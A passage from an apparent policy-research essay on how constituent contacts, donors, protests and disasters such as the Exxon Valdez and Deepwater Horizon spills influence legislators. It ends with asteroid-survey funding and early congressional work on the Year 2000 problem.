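Coppock at first concluded that legislators had also passed the results on to colleagues with similar politics, which would have nearly doubled the effect. But because of a coding error, the analysis had treated all legislators as equally close to one another. He withdrew the conclusion in a 2017 correction because the new estimate of the indirect effect ranged from a fall of 32.5 points to a rise of 20. The experiment was too small to detect spillovers, so it neither supports nor contradicts the cue-taking that Zelizer found among officemates.

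A few messages from voters may also be enough to change votes. In *Contacting your legislator?*, the communication researcher Daniel Bergan describes his studies of coalitions in New Hampshire and Michigan that were asking citizens to contact their lawmakers. In the New Hampshire experiment, published in 2009, volunteers who supported an upcoming bill sent about three emails to each of a randomly chosen group of state legislators. The campaign increased votes for the bill by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each of the 400 members of the New Hampshire House represents only about 3,300 people, so three people emailing one of them is proportionally equivalent to about 700 people emailing a US representative, who has about 760,000 constituents.

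In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) repeated the test by telephone. In 2011 the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan was campaigning for a bill requiring every public school to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm called constituents of randomly chosen legislators, read them a short account of a boy who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to connect them at once to their legislator's office. The researchers set a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls to each of these legislators over two weeks, and none to the control group. Being assigned to receive calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage.

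*Writing Your Representatives* describes both effects as statistically significant. If that means the usual 5 per cent level, symmetric 95 per cent confidence intervals would exclude zero and reach no higher than 40 points in New Hampshire and 24 in Michigan. The true effect in either state could still be only a few points.

In Michigan, 65 calls had no detectably greater effect than 22, but the experiment was too small to rule out differences between the three targets. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough to influence them. Bergan expects weaker effects on issues that get more publicity or divide the parties. The bullying bill got little press coverage and neither party had a settled position on it, though it had some opponents, including at least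 one conservative Christian group and some Republicans who thought it promoted gay rights.

### Why these experiments moved votes

Zelizer's briefings had their clearest effect on cosponsorship, whereas the polls, emails and calls changed votes. This is partly because the researchers chose different bills. Bergan and Cole, for instance, worked with a bill that reached a final vote. Zelizer could learn little from roll calls, so he mainly measured cosponsorship.

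The requests also differed. The Michigan callers asked for a yes vote, while the members in Zelizer's study heard about bills whose sponsors were still seeking signatures.

The results may also differ because a legislator can decline to cosponsor a bill without anyone in the district noticing, while even missing a floor vote can leave a record. If so, information about voters should matter most just before a roll call, and information about a bill's contents should matter whenever a member is deciding whether to cosponsor. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments also differ in state, year and subject, so they cannot confirm it. A better test would assign some legislators a briefing and others a set of constituent calls on the same bill, then record both cosponsorships and votes.

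The larger effect for constituents, 12 points against 5 for experts, does not show that constituents are more persuasive. Zelizer's control group cosponsored only 8 per cent of the time, so a 12-point rise would have more than doubled the rate. Members are also easier to sway in a closely contested vote, because many are undecided.

### Who gets the meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors get better meetings with legislators' offices than other constituents do. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 US House offices to each meet with about a dozen of the group's local members, who wanted the representative to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. All of these members had given money to political campaigns. CREDO Action described them as "local campaign donors" in its emails to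 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" in its emails to the other 127.

| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
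| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. Donors met a member or chief of staff in 8 of 64 offices, compared with 3 of 127 for the comparison group. Because there were so few of these meetings, the 10-point difference has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. The evidence that donors gain some extra access is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gain four or five times as much.

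The emails did not claim that the visitors had given to that particular representative. An office may have hoped for a future donation, or it may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill, a possibility that Kalla and Broockman acknowledge. Either way, a campaign with no donors is at a disadvantage, because its experts are more likely to brief a junior aide, and whether the legislator hears the argument then depends on that aide. Donors may not have this advantage with every kind of official. Researchers who sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states did not find that donors got better treatment, though officials have much less discretion over answering a records request than over granting a half-hour meeting.

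The better meetings did not visibly increase support for the bill. Only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, an equal share of each group, and several of them had never replied to the meeting request. The House never voted on the bill. Nine cosponsors are too few to show whether access affects legislation, so the experiment provides evidence about representatives' attention but almost none about their positions.

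### School strikes and what MPs said

Protest publicly shows how much people care. In late 2018 the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began a sit-in outside her country's parliament, and over the following year pupils around the world walked out of school on Fridays to demand action on climate change. As Flückiger, Fabel, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) note in *The relationship between the youth-led Fridays for Future climate movement and voting*, people too young to vote or hold office have few other ways to influence politicians. Most of the pupils could not vote, so legislators had to guess what the strikes meant for how adults would vote.

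Barrie, Fleming and Rowan tested whether these strikes changed what British members of parliament (MPs) talked about. They collected about 2.4 million tweets and 150,000 Commons speeches by 553 MPs between the elections of June 2017 and December 2019, and searched them for phrases such as "climate change" and "climate breakdown". They used the movement's own map of protests to identify which constituencies had one on which day.

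MPs as a group posted 5.9 climate tweets a day in 2017 and 2018 and 33.9 a day in 2019, while mentions of the climate in parliamentary speeches rose from 1.0 to 3.6 a day. But the protests, the news and the politics were all changing at the same time. To isolate the effect of a local protest, the researchers compared each MP with that MP's own average and removed anything that changed for all MPs in the same week or month. For example, if pupils marched in Leeds but not in Lincoln on a Friday, the researchers tested whether the Leeds MP departed further from their usual behaviour than the Lincoln MP did.

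On the day of a local protest, an MP posted 0.21 more climate tweets than usual (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.29), or about one extra tweet for every five protests. Averaged over that day and the next, the effect was about half as large, at 0.11 tweets a day (0.07 to 0.15), which is consistent with almost all the extra tweeting happening on the day itself. MPs did not tweet more beforehand, and the effect also appeared for the first protest in a constituency, when an MP had less chance to hold back a tweet for the occasion.

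The strikes had no detectable effect on speeches in the Commons. Most took place on Fridays, when MPs are often in their constituencies, so the researchers also counted speeches over the following week and on the next day that Parliament sat. The estimates stayed close to zero and changed sign from one method to another. In October 2019, two petitions with over 100,000 signatures each led to debates on deforestation and on restoring nature, which gave MPs an easy opportunity to mention the climate. MPs whose constituencies had many protests, including recent ones, were somewhat more likely to speak, but the differences were not statistically significant.

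The setting should have favoured the protesters. All the main British parties had climate policies, so MPs could agree with the strikers without breaking with their colleagues, and each MP answers to a single constituency. Even so, MPs responded mostly by tweeting, which took almost no effort. Speaking time in the Commons is limited, and in 2019 Brexit took up an unusual amount of it.

But the method removes whatever changed for all MPs at once, including any effect that the movement had on the whole country. Thunberg spoke at Parliament in April 2019, the month of a large civil disobedience campaign by the British group Extinction Rebellion. The following week, MPs endorsed a motion declaring a "climate emergency", and the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn cited the recent upsurge in climate activism when he introduced it. If the movement caused MPs to endorse the motion, comparing Leeds with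 Lincoln would not detect that effect. At a larger scale, Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) find that climate protests increased Google searches and press coverage in the United States and Europe. They also present evidence that protests led British politicians to give the climate more priority, but describe it as only suggestive.

An experiment on politicians gives some evidence that protest can influence them directly. In 2017 Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian MPs news reports of protests. The reports made the MPs rate the issue as more important, move closer to the protesters' position and say they were more likely to act, by around 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The effect was small, and the experiment measured only what the MPs said immediately after seeing the reports.

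### Protest, votes and backlash

Protest could change how a legislature votes by persuading sitting members or by helping to elect different ones. Several American studies, including those by Gillion (2012) and Gause (2022), link protests in a district to how its representative voted. Researchers have to separate the effect of the protest from that of the opinion behind it, since a district with large marches usually contains many voters who agree with the marchers. Hussain and colleagues find that the Fridays for Future strikes increased support for Green parties in the 2019 European Parliament elections. Legislators who see a rival party gain votes after a protest have firmer evidence that it could lose them votes than the protest itself could provide.

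Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites research by Agnone (2007), who found that politicians are more likely to follow public opinion when protests make it salient. The organisation funds climate protest, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. If protest works by amplifying existing opinion, it will do little for campaigners concerned with a risk about which most people have no opinion yet.

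Disruptive protest gets attention more reliably than it wins support. Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges, and Just Stop Oil, another British group, used similar tactics from 2022 to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) used surveys and an analysis of press coverage to examine whether the group harmed its cause. The group gained a great deal of coverage but did little to broaden public awareness of climate change. However, it made the licences more prominent and forced politicians to address them in public. The study did not find that the protests had turned the public or policymakers against Britain's target of net zero emissions.

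Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, claiming that it had won a ban on new oil and gas licences. The campaign may not have caused the ban, since Britain had also changed government in July 2024. There is better evidence that the group put a specific decision on the agenda.

The opposition that emerged largely targeted the protesters. Policy Exchange, a British think tank that has received money from oil companies, recommended tougher policing of protest in its 2019 report "Extremism Rebellion". According to the climate news outlet Drilled, the changes it urged are now law, and in 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, thanked the think tank for helping to draft the policing bill. Michel Forst, the UN Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders, has warned Britain about its new protest laws. Part of the attention Parliament paid to Extinction Rebellion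 went to the roadblocks instead of the climate. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), from the University of Copenhagen, also reports that disruptive actions raise awareness of climate change but risk a backlash.

### When public concern does not move votes

Organised campaigns, whether about the climate or AI, make it easy to send thousands of identical emails, so each email is weaker evidence that its sender cares. In surveys, congressional staff say that personal messages from constituents carry more weight than form letters, and even more than lobbyists. Staff may be describing how they would like to behave, but their answer fits the idea that a message is stronger evidence of concern when it takes more effort to send. The Michigan calls fell between form letters and personal messages. A consulting firm prompted them and supplied the facts, but each caller still had to speak to the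 legislator's office.

None of these experiments shows that the same method works on an issue that is already widely debated. During the fight over Brexit, the campaign group People's Vote ran a large experiment in which it urged supporters to lobby MPs who disagreed with them, but it mainly tested whether the group's emails could get supporters to write. An MP who has already received thousands of messages and has a party line to follow presumably learns less from another message than a New Hampshire legislator learns from three.

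Majority support can also be too weak to matter. In the Grid Storm example, 65 per cent support the bill and 35 per cent oppose it, yet a member who votes for it loses a net 1,100 votes because its opponents care more. The same could easily happen with real precautions, since people know whether they would pay for a precaution but not whether it would save them from a rare disaster. A campaign that raised support from 65 to 75 per cent, with the same shares of each side voting on the issue, would reduce the member's loss to 500 votes. Doubling the share of supporters who vote on the issue instead, from 1 to 2 per cent, would reduce it slightly more, to 450.

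British MPs seem to respond to how much a remedy would burden voters as well as to how concerned voters are about the risk. *High emissions, low engagement?* compares estimates of constituents' carbon footprints with what their MPs say in Parliament. MPs whose constituents have carbon-intensive lifestyles pay considerably less attention to cutting emissions, especially if they are Conservatives, and the gap is wider in marginal seats. This is a correlation, and such constituencies differ in other ways too. But an MP who could lose the next election has the most reason to worry about voters who would have to drive less or replace a boiler, even if those voters tell pollsters they are concerned about the climate.

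## How disasters and accidents change the agenda

A disaster shows voters the harm that a precaution might have prevented and gives legislators who already wanted a law a stronger argument. Researchers have studied how much this matters by counting hearings and votes, and by comparing accidents that led to laws with accidents that did not.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences, which Birkland (2018) considers too broad. In the 1990s, Birkland's *After Disaster* had narrowed the term to events that meet five conditions, though some well-known disasters meet them only in part.

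| Condition | Clear case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| It happens suddenly | The tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska in March 1989 | At Love Canal, New York, waste that a company had buried decades earlier seeped into homes before the president declared an emergency in 1978 |
| It is rare | A reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 | Ten more oil spills hit US waters in the 17 months after the Exxon Valdez |
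| It does harm, or shows that worse harm is possible | A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed some 3,500 people in December 1984 | Experts dispute whether the radiation from Three Mile Island hurt anyone |
| The harm falls on a particular place or group | Oil from the Exxon Valdez fouled Prince William Sound | The European heatwave of 2003 killed people across a continent |
| The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time | The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and was in the news within hours | Soviet officials knew about the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 for two days before they told the public |

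The first and last conditions matter because they leave officials and companies no time to prepare a reassuring explanation. If a regulator learns of a leak six months before the public does, it can announce the problem and the repair on the same day. When harm is concentrated, the victims can organise, and a member of Congress has to speak for them. Three Mile Island qualifies mainly because of the harm it might have caused, which both sides could argue about.

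An event can meet all five conditions without attracting attention or changing the agenda, so Birkland calls such an event a potential focusing event.

### From visible harm to a law, or to nothing

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) examines what happens after a disaster. Suppose a solar storm destroys several transformers and leaves a city dark for a month. Television news shows hospitals running out of fuel, and committees replace their planned hearings with hearings on the blackout. The engineers who had spent years promoting the Grid Storm Act recruit allies and argue that every city is in danger. The electricity companies try to contain the issue by saying that the transformers were unusually old and that repairs are under way. Congress may then pass the bill, pass a weaker one, or adjourn without passing either.

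Birkland traced this process through testimony at congressional hearings on oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes. He looked at which problems witnesses raised and whether they supported existing policy. If an event has focused attention, later witnesses should talk more about the problem it exposed, and more of them should criticise the policy that failed to prevent it. He found that most such events changed the dominant issues in their field. They could also mobilise groups, which often tried to expand or contain the issue.

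The four fields differed mainly in who was ready to use the event. After hurricanes, officials from the damaged areas asked for relief, but no strong national group asked Congress to prevent future losses. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers could use the damage to argue for research and better building standards. After oil spills, environmental groups confronted the oil industry, and a large spill put the industry on the defensive. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had organised long before the accident, and each side fitted it into the argument it was already making.

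Testimony is a good record of how people argue about a disaster, but committee chairs invite the witnesses, so testimony, like the number of hearings, depends partly on them. More environmentalists may testify after a spill simply because the chair agrees with them.

### How the Exxon Valdez broke a fourteen-year deadlock

In 1975 the Ford administration sent Congress a bill to replace a patchwork of federal and state rules on oil spills. Whoever spilled the oil would pay up to a limit, and a fund financed by the oil industry would cover the rest. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) follows the bill over the next fourteen years. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, sponsored it from the beginning and later chaired the House committee responsible for it. His committee approved some version in every Congress, and the full House passed a version in five of those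 Congresses.

The main obstacle was pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The House generally wanted to spare shippers several sets of liability rules. The bill that the Senate passed in 1986 let states keep all their own rules. Several huge spills during these years did not resolve the disagreement.

| Spill | Date | Gallons | What Congress did next |
|---|---|---|---|
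| Argo Merchant, off Massachusetts | December 1976 | 8.5 million | The House passed the bill, 322 to 59 |
| Amoco Cadiz, off France | March 1978 | 68 million | The Senate passed a different version ten days before the session ended, too late to reconcile the two |
| Ixtoc I well, off Mexico | June 1979 | 125 to 140 million | The House passed the bill, 288 to 11, but negotiators for the two chambers dropped it |
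| Exxon Valdez, Alaska | March 1989 | 11 million | Both chambers passed a bill, which became law in August 1990 |

Spill size does not explain the result. Ixtoc released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez, but off another country's coast. The Argo Merchant ran aground much closer to American voters, but in international waters, and the wind carried most of its oil out to sea. In Alaska, photographers could take pictures of oil-covered birds, sea otters and beaches. The US ocean agency, NOAA (2015), credits these images with shocking the nation into action.

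Another disaster, the contamination at Love Canal, had hurt the oil spill bill's chances by drawing Congress's attention to hazardous waste in 1980. The House attached its oil provisions to the waste bill, but negotiators removed them before the bill passed. Jones notes that the waste law also took the oil bill's nickname, "Superfund".

Jones introduced H.R. 1465, the version that finally succeeded, on 16 March 1989, eight days before the spill. The House passed it by 375 votes to 5 that November and the Senate passed its own version ten days later, according to NOAA's *30 Years Ago*. The two chambers then spent months on a compromise, which both passed unanimously. In *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010), people who had worked on the law recall that pre-emption was among the last disputes they resolved. The House gave way, and states kept the right to impose tougher rules.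 The spill had made it much harder for either side to defend another year without a law, though it had not shown who was right about pre-emption.

According to *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, an analysis of the Act, a comprehensive law was "an unlikely development" before the spill. Fourteen years of failure support that judgement, but other things also changed. President George H. W. Bush had taken office two months before the spill and wanted a record of environmental achievements. George Mitchell of Maine, who had sponsored the Senate's 1986 bill, had just become majority leader. In June 1989, three more spills struck Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas within two days. We can't know what would have happened under the new leaders without the Exxon Valdez, so the size of the spill's contribution is uncertain, though it was probably large.

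### Three Mile Island and Bhopal

The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979. It released radioactive gases and iodine, but it left no visible damage to photograph, as an oil spill does, and no agreed count of victims. Opponents of nuclear power could say that the country had narrowly escaped a catastrophe, and supporters could answer that the reactor's containment had worked.

Congress paid plenty of attention to the Three Mile Island accident. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, counted 52 mentions of it in hearings during the Congress of 1979 and 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, tightened its requirements for emergency planning and operator training, and expanded a programme that stationed inspectors near plants. The commission had first received authority for that programme in 1977, so even here the accident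 sped up a change that had already begun.

Kahn also looked at two House votes on how much the industry should pay after an accident. In December 1975 the House rejected a proposal to remove a $560 million limit on liability, by 217 votes to 176. In July 1987, after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, it voted on raising the limits. About 130 representatives took part in both votes, and roughly 100 of them took the same side each time. Of those who changed, 25 moved against higher liability and 5 moved in favour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a frightening accident wins over opponents, though it does not show that the accidents made members friendlier to the industry, because the two proposals were not identical.

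The Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people in India, but the plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that also made chemicals in the United States. Campaigners for disclosure could therefore ask what American factories were storing near people's homes. Some states had already passed "right-to-know" laws that Congress could draw on.

In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which the article *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* attributes to Bhopal. The act created the Toxics Release Inventory, under which manufacturers above a certain size report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The programme was cheap for the government. In 2004 its division received $6.6 million of the Environmental Protection Agency's $8.4 billion budget. Firms could also keep operating as before, as long as they reported their releases.

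The act passed as part of a law renewing Superfund, which congressional leaders had their own reasons to finish. Jones had attached his oil spill provisions to the same renewal, but the Senate's negotiators made him remove them. Bhopal therefore helped a remedy that already had a model and a bill moving through Congress, while there had been no recent American disaster to help the oil provisions in that bill.

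### Deepwater Horizon: sixty hearings and little new law

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig leased by the oil company BP, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The official estimate was 206 million gallons, almost 20 times the Exxon Valdez spill. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March and more than 200 in May, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*.

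House committees held at least 32 hearings on the Deepwater Horizon spill, and Senate committees held at least 30. Members introduced more than 150 proposals, but only three became law during that Congress, according to a Congressional Research Service report (Hagerty and Ramseur, 2011, *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*). These laws provided or authorised money for spill-related matters but did not address the main policy questions.

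One of those questions concerned the law passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, which made the operator of an offshore well pay for the whole clean-up but normally limited its liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, to $75 million. The House passed a broad bill on drilling safety and spills, and a Senate bill would have removed the limit. The American Petroleum Institute, most Republicans and some Democrats from oil states opposed removing it, arguing that only the largest companies could then afford to drill. The Senate never voted on either bill.

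The Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, early in a two-year Congress, with no national election until the following year. The Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, less than seven months before an election. But both chambers passed a bill within eight months of the Exxon Valdez spill, and in 2010 the Senate failed to do so in about the same time. Participants in the earlier fight told Mulkern that both parties had more moderates then. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that Republicans in 2010 saw a political advantage in defending the limit.

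The polls suggest they were not taking a great risk. Carrigan cites Gallup surveys in which energy production led environmental protection as a priority by 7 points in March 2010. A month after the explosion, the environment led by 16 points, but by the following March energy led again, by 9. BP's agreement to put $20 billion into a claims fund, far more than its $75 million liability limit, probably also made changing the law seem less urgent.

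Congress did pass the RESTORE Act in 2012, which sends 80 per cent of the spill's civil and administrative water-pollution penalties to a fund for restoring the Gulf coast. The act distributed money to five states but did not change the rules for drilling. Scientific American's *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts* reports that former members of the presidential commission on the spill gave Congress a D for its response.

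Federal agencies did more. Within a month, the interior secretary announced the break-up of the Minerals Management Service, which had regulated drilling while also leasing the seabed and collecting the revenue. Carrigan considers the break-up mostly symbolic because the staff kept working together much as before. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 update to *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, the new agencies also issued rules on drilling safety and raised the liability limit to about $134 million at the end of 2014. Counting new statutes would therefore miss most of what the government did.

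### Whether disasters change votes

Kahn wanted to know whether disasters make individual members more willing to vote for regulation. He used 380 House votes on the environment between 1973 and 2002, with the campaign group League of Conservation Voters defining the "pro-environment" side of each. Fifteen of the votes followed and concerned one of five disasters: Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez. He estimated an equation that can be simplified to:

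probability of a pro-environment vote = the member's usual tendency + the effect of the year + B × (1 if the bill concerns a recent disaster, otherwise 0)

B measures how much a disaster changes members' votes. The first two terms account for some members always being greener than others and some years being greener for everyone. The full version also allows for changes in a member's ideology. If the Exxon Valdez spill made members more willing to regulate oil, their 1989 votes on oil spills should have been greener than their votes on other environmental questions that year.

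Across the five disasters, members were less likely to vote for the pro-environment side (B = −5.4 percentage points). They were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to miss a vote on a disaster bill; the average absence rate was 9.8 per cent. Some may have stayed away because they disliked the regulation but did not want to be seen opposing it.

Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists propose stricter bills after a disaster. Suppose a mild bill would normally win 60 per cent of the House and a strict one 45 per cent, and a disaster raises support for each by 10 points. Before the disaster, environmentalists propose the mild bill and get 60 per cent. Afterwards they propose the strict one, which can now pass, and get 55 per cent. Recorded support falls by 5 points even though members have become more willing to regulate.

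The sponsors' records fit this account. The average sponsor of an ordinary environmental bill voted green 57 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the average sponsor of a disaster bill. With so few disaster bills, the gap is only borderline significant. In the votes up to 1998, for which Kahn could identify sponsors, B was −3.3 points. It shrank to −0.7, indistinguishable from zero, once he allowed for how green the sponsor was. But a sponsor's record is only a rough guide to a bill's strictness, which nobody measured directly.

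*Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), the title of a press summary of the study, overstates the result. The League's scorecard usually leaves out near-unanimous votes. The House held eight votes on the oil spill bill in one day, most of them close, and only four are among Kahn's fifteen. His result therefore describes how members divided over disputed provisions, and a disaster can still be the reason a bill reaches the floor.

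The effect also varied widely around the average. Members were 15 points more likely to vote pro-environment on bills that followed Love Canal, and 27 points less likely on those that followed Chernobyl. After Bhopal, Democrats became 6.5 points more likely to vote that way and Republicans 16 points less likely. Representatives who took no money from corporations became 5.7 points more likely to vote for regulation after a disaster. This effect fell by 7.5 points for every additional tenth of a representative's donations that came from corporations. The donations may not be the cause, since companies may give to members who already agree with them about regulation.

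### When a disaster produces a law

Having a proposal already drafted is the clearest advantage after a disaster. Jones's committee had spent fourteen years arguing over limits, funds and exemptions before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so Congress could start with a nearly complete bill. This supports Kingdon's advice to have a solution ready before a policy window opens. But a draft alone is not enough. The same committee had one ready when the Argo Merchant sank, and it did not become law.

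The Exxon Valdez spill added visible harm. Visible harm helps most when an organised group can keep showing it to legislators and explain what would have prevented it. Environmental groups could do this after an oil spill, whereas hurricane victims mostly needed money to rebuild. An identifiable culprit also helps, because legislators can make Exxon or Union Carbide pay without appearing to blame voters. A hurricane has no such culprit, and many of the precautions against it would restrict where voters can build.

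Deepwater Horizon had visible harm, organised environmental groups and an obvious culprit, but no proposal that both parties could accept, and the industry had allies in both. Congress could agree to spend BP's penalties on the Gulf, but not to make every other driller carry a larger risk. These conditions come from a handful of American cases, which cannot show whether the conditions hold elsewhere.

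### Hindsight, quiet disasters and the last accident

Writers often call an event "focusing" only after a law has followed it. If focusing events are defined by whether they change policy, the theory that they change policy cannot be wrong. Birkland's five conditions partly solve this problem because a researcher can apply them before knowing the outcome, although hindsight can still affect judgements such as whether an event was rare. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, also acknowledges that focusing events work differently in different fields and at different times.

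Famous disasters are also a biased sample. Kahn chose five that had become national news, and he mentions a 1986 chemical spill in Basel that killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine but received relatively little coverage. Suppose 50 serious accidents occur, 5 become famous, and 4 of those lead to laws, while the other 45 lead to none. Someone who studied only the famous ones would conclude that disasters lead to laws 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 8 per cent. Jones's history is valuable partly because it includes spills that did not lead to the law he wanted.

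When a law does follow, it may fit the last accident too closely. The Oil Pollution Act required tankers to have double hulls, and E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes* credits it with converting thousands of ships worldwide over 25 years. A second hull can keep oil inside a tanker that hits a reef, but it doesn't help when a well blows out a mile under the sea. Live Science's *Disaster Laws* gives a similar example from mining. American mine-safety law covered the number of exits but not their location, and in the 2006 Sago disaster a collapse cut miners off from the exit.

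Carrigan argues that a weak response to a disaster is not always regrettable, because public opinion may soon swing back, and a strict law passed at the peak of concern could commit the country to rules that most people would no longer choose. A symbolic reorganisation leaves the government free to adjust. This argument depends on the public being right once it has calmed down. After a rare catastrophe, people may return to their old opinion simply because nothing has gone wrong lately, even though the danger has not changed.

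## How legislators have acted before a disaster

In the last section, Congress acted after accidents. With a few other risks, officials acted before anyone was hurt, after something else had made the danger vivid or given it a date. Examples include a collision on another planet, a deadline, an exercise, a novel, a film and a demonstration. It is hard to tell whether these caused the action or only came before it.

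### A comet hits Jupiter

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter with far more energy than all the world's nuclear weapons contain. The same week, the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology voted to make NASA catalogue the large comets and asteroids that might cross Earth's path, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cosmic Collision Has Earthlings Looking Skyward* (1994). A month later, NASA appointed a committee, chaired by Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, to plan a search that would find within ten years, as far as practicable, every such object wider than about one kilometre.

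Most of the preparation for the vote was complete before the comet hit, although the timing suggests that the comet caused the vote. An asteroid had passed close to Earth in 1989, and *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2023) lists it among the events that prompted legislation on asteroids. By 1991 Congress had asked NASA to study the danger. NASA credits this to George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House committee and took a personal interest in the subject. The resulting 1992 report said that a survey could find most one-kilometre objects within a decade, and Brown's committee asked for almost exactly that two years later. Astronomers had also known for more than a year when the comet would hit, so supporters of the survey had time to prepare.

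The comet therefore probably helped a finished proposal overcome its last obstacles. The proposal was also cheap. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who had convened scientists to study the problem for NASA and Congress, estimated that a network of small telescopes would cost about $10 million a year. No industry stood to lose, and the sceptics were mostly other scientists. One astronomer told the Los Angeles Times that he would worry more about a bad can of Spam. David Morrison of NASA replied that if an impact kills a quarter of humanity once every 500,000 years, each person's chance of dying in one is about 1 in 2 million a year. He compared the lifetime risk to that of dying in an earthquake or a plane crash.

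### Asteroid targets without the money to meet them

By July 2014 NASA had found 862 objects of a kilometre or more, about 95 per cent of the estimated total, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). In December 2004 astronomers briefly estimated a nearly 3 per cent chance that the newly discovered asteroid Apophis would hit Earth in 2029, before better observations ruled out an impact that year. In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder target, to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An object that large hits Earth about every 5,000 years, so the chance of an impact during a two-year House term is about 0.04 per cent.

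| Fiscal year | NASA's budget for finding asteroids | Relevant event |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2009 | $4 million a year | Congress set the 140-metre target in 2005 |
| 2013 | $20.5 million | The White House had proposed a fivefold increase in 2010 |
| 2014 | $40 million | A meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 |

The 2005 law had no visible effect on the budget for years. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* notes that NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff. Even Canavan's 1994 cost estimate for a much easier survey was more than twice what NASA was spending.

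The Chelyabinsk meteor was only 18 metres wide, but it blew out windows and injured more than 1,000 people. The House science committee held hearings on asteroids in March and April 2013, according to the American Institute of Physics article *Congress Passes Short Term Funding Bill; NASA's Near-Earth Objects Program Faulted* (2014). NASA's asteroid budget nearly doubled the next year, but it had already grown fivefold before the explosion. Dreier's slides for The Planetary Society conclude that outside events drive asteroid policy, while the money grew mostly because NASA asked for it. NASA had its own reasons to look for asteroids, since it was planning to send astronauts to one at the time. Chelyabinsk may have made the request easier to grant, but the budget figures cannot separate its effect from that of NASA's plans.

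NASA missed the 2020 deadline. In 2014 it had found only about 10 per cent of the objects in the 140-metre class, and a House subcommittee was still examining its progress in May 2025, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025). Even a predictable event does not guarantee funding, as plans to study Apophis show. In April 2029 Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth, close enough to see with the naked eye. NASA was considering reusing an existing mission to study it, but its 2026 budget request proposed ending that mission, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

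### The Year 2000 deadline

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read the year 2000 as 1900. Payrolls, pensions and loan records could go wrong, and some people feared that power stations and aircraft would too. Unlike an asteroid or a solar storm, the problem had a fixed date that everybody knew in advance.

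The Social Security Administration and the Federal Highway Administration each began repairs on their own initiative in 1989, but seven years later the leaders of the highway agency's parent department still had not heard about its work. Congress became involved in 1996. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study and urged President Clinton to appoint someone to direct the repairs, and Representative Stephen Horn, a California Republican, began holding hearings that April.

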